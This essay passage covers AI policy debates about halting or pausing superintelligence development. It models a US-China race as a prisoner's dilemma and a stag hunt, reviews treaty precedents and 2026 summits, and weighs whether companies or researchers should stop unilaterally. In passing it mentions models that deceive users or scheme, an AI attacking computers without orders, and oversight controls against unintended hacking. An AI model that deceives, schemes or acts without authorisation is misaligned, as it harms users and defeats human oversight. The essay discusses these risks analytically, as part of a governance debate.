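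An auditor can check a model's age or count chips much more easily than judge whether a model is scheming. But limits on age or compute apply equally to safe and dangerous models, so a company could respect a compute cap and still release a model that deceives its users. Lifland prefers compute caps but also wants governments to be able to block individual models. He expects those decisions to be contested, but thinks they would be better than leaving companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

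If an international body demanded real evidence of safety from every developer, a conditional pause could do most of what a halt is meant to do, but it would begin only after somebody noticed the danger. The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by banning any work that materially advances towards superintelligence. Supporters of conditional pauses could get nearly the same protection by setting the threshold far below any plausible danger. But today's models are so capable that a threshold that low might require developers to stop now.

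## Whether states would agree to a halt and keep it

An international halt, or a conditional pause strict enough to replace one, can work only if governments adopt it. Many people who take the danger seriously still think adoption is politically impossible, because no country would stop while its rivals might carry on. Whether they are right depends largely on what leaders expect a superintelligence to do to the country that builds it.

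### Why countries race, and when they would rather stop

Suppose that only the United States and China can build a superintelligence, and each must decide whether to stop or race. On an illustrative scale, each country gets 0 points if there is a catastrophe and 60 if both stop. The first to build a safe superintelligence gets 100, and the other gets 20 because it survives but has to live with a dominant rival. A country that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

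If a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the two countries can expect these scores, with the American score first:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 60, 60 | 19, 95 |
| United States races | 95, 19 | 57, 57 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China stops, the United States gets a payoff of 95 by racing and 60 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 57 by racing and 19 by stopping. China is in the same position, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 57 even though each would get 60 if both stopped.

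A treaty can solve a prisoner's dilemma by making cheating worse than complying. If inspectors noticed a secret project early enough for the other side to catch up, cheating would only start a race worth 57 points, compared with 60 for stopping. But a state that wasn't caught in time would get 95, so inspectors would have to catch more than 92% of secret projects in time for stopping to be the better choice. Few governments would rely on inspections working that well for a gain of three points.

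If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, the scores look very different:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 60, 60 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that races when its rival has stopped now gets 5 points instead of 60, because its superintelligence will probably kill its own people too. If the rival is racing, the country still does slightly better by racing, in case the superintelligence turns out to be safe. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Each country wants to stop if it trusts the other to stop.

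With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when leaders put the risk above 40%, because racing alone is then worth less to them than a halt. The threshold is lower for leaders who are happier with the world as it is. If they valued a halt at 90 points, the threshold would be 10%.

The trust they need also depends on the risk. If p is the chance of catastrophe, a country should stop when the chance that its rival will also stop is above

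2(1 − p) / 3p

Leaders who put the danger from AI development at 50% have to be 67% sure that their rival will keep to a halt. Those who put it at 70% have to be 29% sure, and those who put it at 95% only 4%. Inspections therefore matter most to leaders who think the danger is serious but far from certain.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think people who expect countries to cheat are imagining that building advanced AI carries a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take those odds. But they believe the real odds are far worse, so a government that understood them would want a treaty for its own protection. As evidence that even hostile states avoid destroying themselves, they point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

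Everyone has seen what a nuclear weapon does, but the danger from superintelligence rests on a theory that many experts reject. Supporters of a halt therefore have to convince leaders of the danger before a treaty will appeal to them.

### When one side doubts the danger

Suppose American leaders put the risk at 95% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. China expects 95 points from racing alone and 60 from a halt, so it races whatever the United States does. American leaders who foresee this expect 1 point from stopping and 3 from racing, so they race too, even though they expect the race to kill them. The result is the same if the two countries' estimates are swapped.

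Yudkowsky and Soares reply that frightened countries can also threaten the doubter. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all treated an attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their survival, a leader who disagreed would probably not defy them. Suppose the coalition has a chance d of destroying a forbidden project, and the doubter gets 40 points if it does. Racing is then worth 40d + 95(1 − d), which is less than 60 if d is above 64%. A coalition of great powers might have that high a chance against a small country. It could not credibly make the same threat against the United States or China, so both governments have to want the halt.

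A country that doubts the danger might still want a halt if it expected to lose the race. Suppose the risk is 5% and the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first. China then expects 34 points from a race and 60 from a halt, so it would much prefer the halt. The United States expects 80 points from a race, so it would refuse a halt even if inspectors caught every violation. It would accept one only if it put the risk above about 29%.

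President Trump reasons similarly. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

### What earlier restraint achieved

Katja Grace argued for more optimism in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay. She wrote that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, partly because they assumed that nobody can resist a valuable technology. People have resisted many, including vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Countries have also held back from nuclear power, geoengineering and genetic modification of humans, often without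 a treaty.

Grace added that coordination does not require a world government. People who believe a technology will kill them have their own reasons not to build it, and they can persuade others, including researchers in rival countries. She also tried some simple models of an AI race and found it far from obvious whether a country in such a race should speed up or slow down.

Her examples refute the idea that every useful technology is inevitable. They are weaker evidence about a race between great powers, because nobody expected a streptococcus vaccine to give a country global dominance. Weapons treaties are better evidence about how states behave in such a race.

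Nuclear weapons have spread less under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares count the eighty years since the first bomb as a success, and think another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

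However, the treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. It mainly restricted countries that were behind, while a halt on AI would have to stop the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union did later agree to limit themselves, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But each side kept enough to destroy the other, so undetected cheating would have gained it little, whereas a few months of undetected work on a superintelligence might give one side a decisive advantage.

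The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments were suspicious, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

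The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet scientists believed it was still cheating, as their own country was. In a stag hunt, such a belief is enough to make a country break an agreement it would otherwise want to keep. The draft treaties on AI avoid the convention's main mistake by relying on inspections, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory.

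Restraint on human cloning has needed much less enforcement. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody is known to have cloned a human baby. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. The restraint has held because cloning a person is dangerous for the child, offends most people and gives a country no advantage over its rivals. Leaders would have to see superintelligence in a similar way before a halt could be as easy to keep.

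One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. There are good reasons to agree, since governments owned the missiles and could count them, while private companies build AI and sell it to millions of customers. But a halt would require governments to forgo something that does not exist yet, which states have usually found easier than giving up weapons they already have.

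### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected them to meet again in Miami in December. At the Washington summit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. In nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither promised to limit its own AI.

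Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if an AI system attacked Chinese computers without orders, American officials could explain that the attack was not deliberate.

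The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the original hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within two months they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, but they did not limit the number of their missiles until 1972. A hotline can therefore be the beginning of arms control, though the agreements that really constrain the two sides may take another decade, and many researchers expect superintelligence sooner than that.

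In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that competition between the countries would not affect this agreement. In the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

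Xi has publicly been more open to cooperation than Trump. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). But he did not offer to slow down. In September, two days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI.

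Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that many in China see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect America's lead. A professor at the University of Hong Kong described Amodei's essay as "self-serving editorializing", published just as Chinese models were catching up. This suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

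American opponents fear the reverse, that a slowdown would give the lead to China. Both fears make sense if one country would have to slow down more than the other. A halt that bound both countries equally would remove part of the problem, but it would leave the United States with the better existing models.

The two governments are not close to discussing such a halt. Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Forlini interviewed, thinks Xi wants a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models. But the countries have not agreed on basic matters such as which models to test and how, and Triolo thinks any agreement is "a long way" off.

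### Opposition in Washington

Trump's position is the biggest immediate obstacle to a halt. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). Later that month he ruled out "putting on brakes" and compared the fear that AI will kill everyone to what he calls the hoax of global warming. In November he still opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

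Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, have not ruled out some guardrails. But Johnson told Fox Business that "we do not need a moratorium", because the United States would "lose the race to China" (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Better inspections might persuade someone like Johnson if his main worry is that China would cheat, but they would not persuade Trump, who denies the danger and thinks his country is winning.

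On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models, and the sixth, NVIDIA, designs the chips. Mascellino lists four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
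2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord doesn't require any of them to slow down or stop, even if an auditor finds that the controls have failed. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so a president who wanted regulation could build on the accord.

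Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that neither major American legislation nor global cooperation is likely before a serious incident. The history of the hotline supports this view. But the incident would have to be more frightening than the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not change Trump's mind.

### The United Nations and national legislatures

Other governments showed more concern at the United Nations in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international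 scheme to govern AI.

These calls for pacing and control fell well short of a halt. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted every country to go further. His demands include requiring companies to get a licence before developing AI systems, holding executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halting recursive self-improvement. He also wants countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. That would give countries without frontier developers some influence, because companies need their customers, but it would do little to stop a secret military project.

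Campaigners have had modest success in national legislatures. In Britain, Miotti's group, ControlAI, had persuaded more than 100 members of Parliament's two houses by December 2025 to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which is a much smaller step than supporting a halt. In the United States, the bill that Sanders and Casar presented would ban superintelligence outright, but even a bipartisan effort in the Senate to pass milder rules had stalled by late September. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to return to it after the November elections.

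The Republicans lost those elections, in which AI was one of the issues. Barack Obama had urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs, and voters in both parties were objecting to data centres near their homes. A Democratic Congress may be more willing to regulate AI companies, but a candidate who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills has not promised to support an international halt. Trump can also veto bills and will direct American diplomacy until January 2029.

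### What voters want

American voters are much more worried about AI than President Trump is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported a poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for going faster.

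Fear of extinction is also widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though they worried much more about other people using AI to do harm. A halt on new models would not stop people from using existing models harmfully.

Public support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. A year earlier, before the Hugging Face attack, just under two-thirds of respondents to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, and its question included a reassuring condition for ending the pause. Nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily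 regulated development, so many respondents must have supported both that and a pause.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about competing approaches to AI, and a majority preferred measures for deploying it safely over either an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Amodei's position is therefore closer to public opinion than MIRI's.

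MIRI's proposed halt would let people keep using today's models, so it is not quite a ban on AI. Some voters who reject a ban might accept the halt, but they might become less willing once they heard about foreign inspectors in American data centres or possible war with a country that refused to stop.

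## Whether one company or country should stop alone

Governments are far from halting AI development, and AI companies continue to train stronger models. Someone who thinks those models might kill everyone could stop building them now and hope that others follow. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against this approach in "Against SURA", an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

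Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes in full three demands that Alexander attributes to supporters of SURA. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect their rivals to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment. A country that understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do. Alexander objects that the demands include no plan for what happens if the race continues.

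Alexander's first choice is a global pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even after a supporter explains repeatedly that China would slow its training too. But Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that humanity's chance of survival therefore depends largely on what AI companies do without one. Mowshowitz disagrees with most of Alexander's essay but calls this its strongest point.

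### Building a lead and spending it

Alexander's fallback is for careful companies to win the race. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. The companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
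3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

A unilateral stop would ruin this plan from the start. Only people who worry about alignment would listen to a call to stop, so careless companies would lead when AI became dangerous. If only worried employees quit, the remaining staff would also be less careful. Alexander therefore thinks SURA sacrifices the fallback for the sake of a global pause, and he doubts it even makes one more likely.

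The fallback is useful only if the lead is long enough. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic is already following a similar plan and will probably have less than a month of lead to use. If alignment research halved the remaining risk each year, a six-month lead would cut a 20% risk to 14.1%, but a one-month lead would cut it only to 18.9%. If AI made the research ten times as fast, a one-month lead would cut the risk to 11.2%. The fallback therefore relies heavily on AI doing alignment research that people can trust.

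If several careful companies paused together, they would have more time than one pausing alone, because only the careless companies would still be catching up. But they would first have to agree on which companies were careful, and competition law might hinder this. CA23 also lists points in favour of Anthropic's strategy, including that commercial success gives the company influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

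The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks for AI models, sponsored the post and has an interest in AI development continuing, but Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship. He argues that delays and extra monitoring set a company back, and that only companies with a lead can accept them. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a company that paused now would waste its lead. He expects such a pause to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

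Even if Decker is right about the three years, the careful companies can keep their lead for that long only by racing the whole time, which brings the dangerous systems closer. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a call for a pause amounts to a call for a permanent stop. But that uncertainty is a problem for the fallback too, because the leading company would have to decide when its AI was safe enough to release. Decker thinks people will have to settle for alignment being solved well enough, just as they settle for understanding one another's words without proof. A mistake about a superintelligence might not be as easy to correct as most misunderstandings between people, though.

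### What a unilateral stop has to achieve

The overall chance that things go well is

a × g + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the chance of a global pause, g is the chance that things go well if there is one, and f is the chance that the fallback succeeds if there isn't. If a is 10%, g is 90% and f is 40%, the overall chance that things go well is 45%. If a careful company stops alone and this lowers f to 30%, a has to rise to 25% to keep the overall chance at 45%.

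In general, if a unilateral stop lowers f by d, it has to raise a by

(1 − a) × d / (g − f + d)

The table keeps a at 10% and g at 90%, and assumes that the stop destroys a quarter of the fallback's chance of success:

| Fallback's chance of success | Its chance after a unilateral stop | Rise needed in the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75% | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 15% | 6 points |
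| 40% | 30% | 15 points |
| 60% | 45% | 30 points |
| 80% | 60% | 60 points |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show why two people with the same view of politics can disagree about SURA. If the fallback is almost certain to fail, a company loses very little by stopping, so even a small effect on governments would justify it. If the fallback has a 60% chance of working, stopping would be justified only if it made a global pause at least four times as likely.

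According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of these beliefs:

- Alignment is almost hopeless, at least in a race.
- Racing burns valuable time.
- Resignations raise awareness and help to bring about a pause.
- Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself.

If alignment has almost no chance of succeeding during a race, f is small. If racing brings dangerous systems sooner, a company that stops may delay them a little, which lowers d and gives governments more time to negotiate. If resignations work, they raise a. The calculation leaves out the belief that racing is wrong in itself.

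Pessimism about alignment supports a unilateral stop only if a global pause would greatly improve the odds. If f were 5% but g were only 10%, the stop would have to raise the chance of a global pause by 18 percentage points, instead of 1.3, to be justified. Few supporters of a pause would put g that low, though, because people would at least be safe from superintelligence while the pause lasted.

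Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander mainly about d. He accepts that the fallback would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped. But each of them decides separately, and he thinks one more stop could help or hurt the fallback. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even the fallback on balance. For example, a public resignation might make the remaining companies spend more on safety. If a stop did help the fallback on balance, d would be negative, and the stop would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for a global pause.

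He is probably right that one more developer stopping can have a different effect from many stopping, but the effect also depends on who stops. If the only company with a useful lead gives it up, the fallback may be lost.

### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Irving thinks Alexander's essay attacks a strawman, and that Alexander admits this far into the essay. In the version of a unilateral pause that Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with others, and offers to adapt it later with other companies and governments. If the others don't pause, it resumes training.

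A pause of only a few months limits what the company can lose. If it lowered the fallback's chance of success from 40% to 38%, instead of to 30%, the chance of a global pause would have to rise by only 3.5 percentage points, instead of 15, to make up for the loss.

A company could take even less risk by promising to pause once its rivals do. Irving disputes that this promise would be easier to get, because the evidence about rivals is so ambiguous. If each company waits for clear evidence from the others, none of them will pause. A company that pauses first at least removes the doubt about its own intentions.

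A company that pauses alone still has to decide when to resume. If a rival delays one model by six weeks, the company could count that as following the pause or ignoring it, and its investors would prefer the second because it would let the company resume. Rivals who know that the pause will lapse can also just wait. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances and favours the least responsible developers. Embedded evaluators could now provide some of those assurances.

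Anthropic has already tried part of Irving's plan. It has delayed its next model by six weeks and, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But it didn't stop its capabilities research, and Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard for Anthropic rather than an attempt to start a wider pause.

Under Lifland's plan, the United States would resume development slowly if talks with China failed, and he and his colleagues would also look for ways to slow China down. A country is better placed than a company to pause alone, because its laws bind all its developers, so no careless domestic rival can take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over China would allow a pause of about six months.

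A developer that is behind does not delay superintelligence by stopping alone. If China stopped, American companies would still reach superintelligence at about the same date, unless the United States felt safe enough to slow down as well.

### Is the fallback a race under another name?

Buterin compares Alexander's fallback with a much cruder call for America to win the AI race. He finds Alexander's version wiser and better intentioned, but thinks the two are "basically the exact same thing". The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

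Buterin bases his objection on ideas that Alexander defended in the 2010s. In one essay, Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin thinks the fallback abandons this ideal. A lead in AI gives its owner the same power whether or not the owner deserves it, and people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they deserve it. He prefers to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

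If every company that considers itself careful races for a lead, they create the race they all say they fear. But Buterin's test doesn't show that a company should stop unconditionally. If everyone followed the rule "stop if the others stop", they could also all stop together, and no company would have to give up its lead to a rival that broke the rule.

Alexander replied along these lines. He is in favour of bargaining, he wrote, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He offered four comparisons:

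- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He thinks war is evil, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He would like every country to disarm, but no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but if honest people left, bad people would dominate it.

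Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes this reply and offers his own comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to do it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, to seize power before a rival does. In the last, a company works on AI safety until it decides to build a doomsday device, because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

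In Alexander's examples, such as a Ukrainian victory, a win for the better side is at least tolerable, whereas Pace's doomsday device would destroy the world whoever built it. The choice between the analogies depends on how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a careless one's. If the careful company's had a 40% chance of going well and the careless company's had a 10% chance, Alexander's comparisons would be reasonable, though still grim. If the chances were 5% and 4%, Pace's would fit much better.

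Pace's example of the militias also assumes a government that can arrest both militias. No authority has that power over all the world's AI developers, although a national government has it over the developers in its own country. A government could follow Pace's analogy by restraining careful and careless companies alike. If the government does nothing, the careful company has a harder decision.

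### Resignation as a strategy

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, asks safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that the right company or country has to win the race, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

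Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose public resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. An employee who reasons this way may be right that leaving alone would change little, but if hundreds reason the same way, they never find out what they could have achieved together.

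A resignation can influence other employees. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains that Coxon's departure prompted him to say more about his own. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Amodei's plan for pacing followed within days of Coxon's resignation, but the attack and the employees' letter had already increased the pressure on him, so nobody can tell how much the resignation contributed to the plan.

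People who leave can also keep working on safety. Benton was about to join METR. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit, which has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. His appeal therefore benefits his own project, but it also answers part of Alexander's worry, because researchers who move there would still work on alignment. They would, however, no longer influence the careful companies' models.

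Staff who stay may also help a company's reputation. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argues that OpenAI once attracted talented people through its nonprofit structure and that Anthropic now attracts them by talking about safety. If he is right, a safety researcher who stays may make it easier for the company to hire people who build stronger models.

Publicity also attracts opponents. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes a wave of attacks on former employees and others who warn about AI. Twitter accounts accused them of taking part in a paid influence campaign, and Johnston found industry insiders and political groups spreading the accusation. The accusation has persuaded several politicians and reached the White House. Decker adds that if critics treat working at an AI company as indecent, the companies will dismiss warnings as a ploy. Both are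 reasons to think resignations could make a global pause less likely, though any effective warning would probably provoke some backlash.

Resigning probably does less good and more harm as more people leave. The first well-known researcher to resign attracts a lot of attention and the company loses only one person, but by the fiftieth resignation there is much less attention and the safety team may be nearly empty. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about the next few resignations while Alexander is right about what would happen if everyone followed Bengio's advice. The argument against leaving is much weaker for staff who make models more capable, unless they use their position to make the company more careful.

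### The duty not to take part

Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do. They would refuse to help build a superintelligence even if refusing made a catastrophe slightly more likely, so their reason for stopping alone doesn't depend on whether it makes a global pause more likely.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it with more zeal. Adding up the consequences suggests that George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the fact that George would be making the weapons himself, against his deepest convictions. An engineer at a frontier company who cares about alignment is in much the same position, but may believe the work could also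 cure diseases.

Following the duty can put others at much greater risk. In the earlier example, a unilateral stop lowered the fallback's chance of success from 40% to 30%. If the stop did nothing to bring about a global pause, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 45% to 36%. If failure kills everyone, that drop means about 750 million more expected deaths. Someone who stops because of the duty has to accept this, while someone who continues has to accept that they may be helping to build the AI that kills everyone.

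An absolute duty also needs a threshold of risk, because almost any powerful technology has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and a rule against all such technologies would forbid much of science. Bengio writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, but waiting carries some risk too. Mowshowitz, who doesn't consider himself a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules as well as by their results), is more flexible. He thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". Alexander's fallback could be such a reason, but its supporters would have to show that their company really is safer and will have a lead it can use.

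It is also unclear who counts as taking part. An engineer who trains stronger models clearly does. A researcher who tests them for deception may make the world safer, but may also help the company release them. An embedded evaluator builds nothing but depends on the company for access. The SURA that Alexander describes would have alignment staff quit along with everyone else. The duty is easier to defend if it applies only to work that makes AI more capable. A company could then move its engineers to alignment, as Irving suggests.

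The duty to stop is less clear for governments, because they must also protect their citizens from what other countries build. A government that refused to fund or permit AI development at home would still have to decide how to stop it abroad. Individual engineers have no comparable responsibility, so they could reasonably resign from a frontier AI company and still oppose a national ban that China would ignore.
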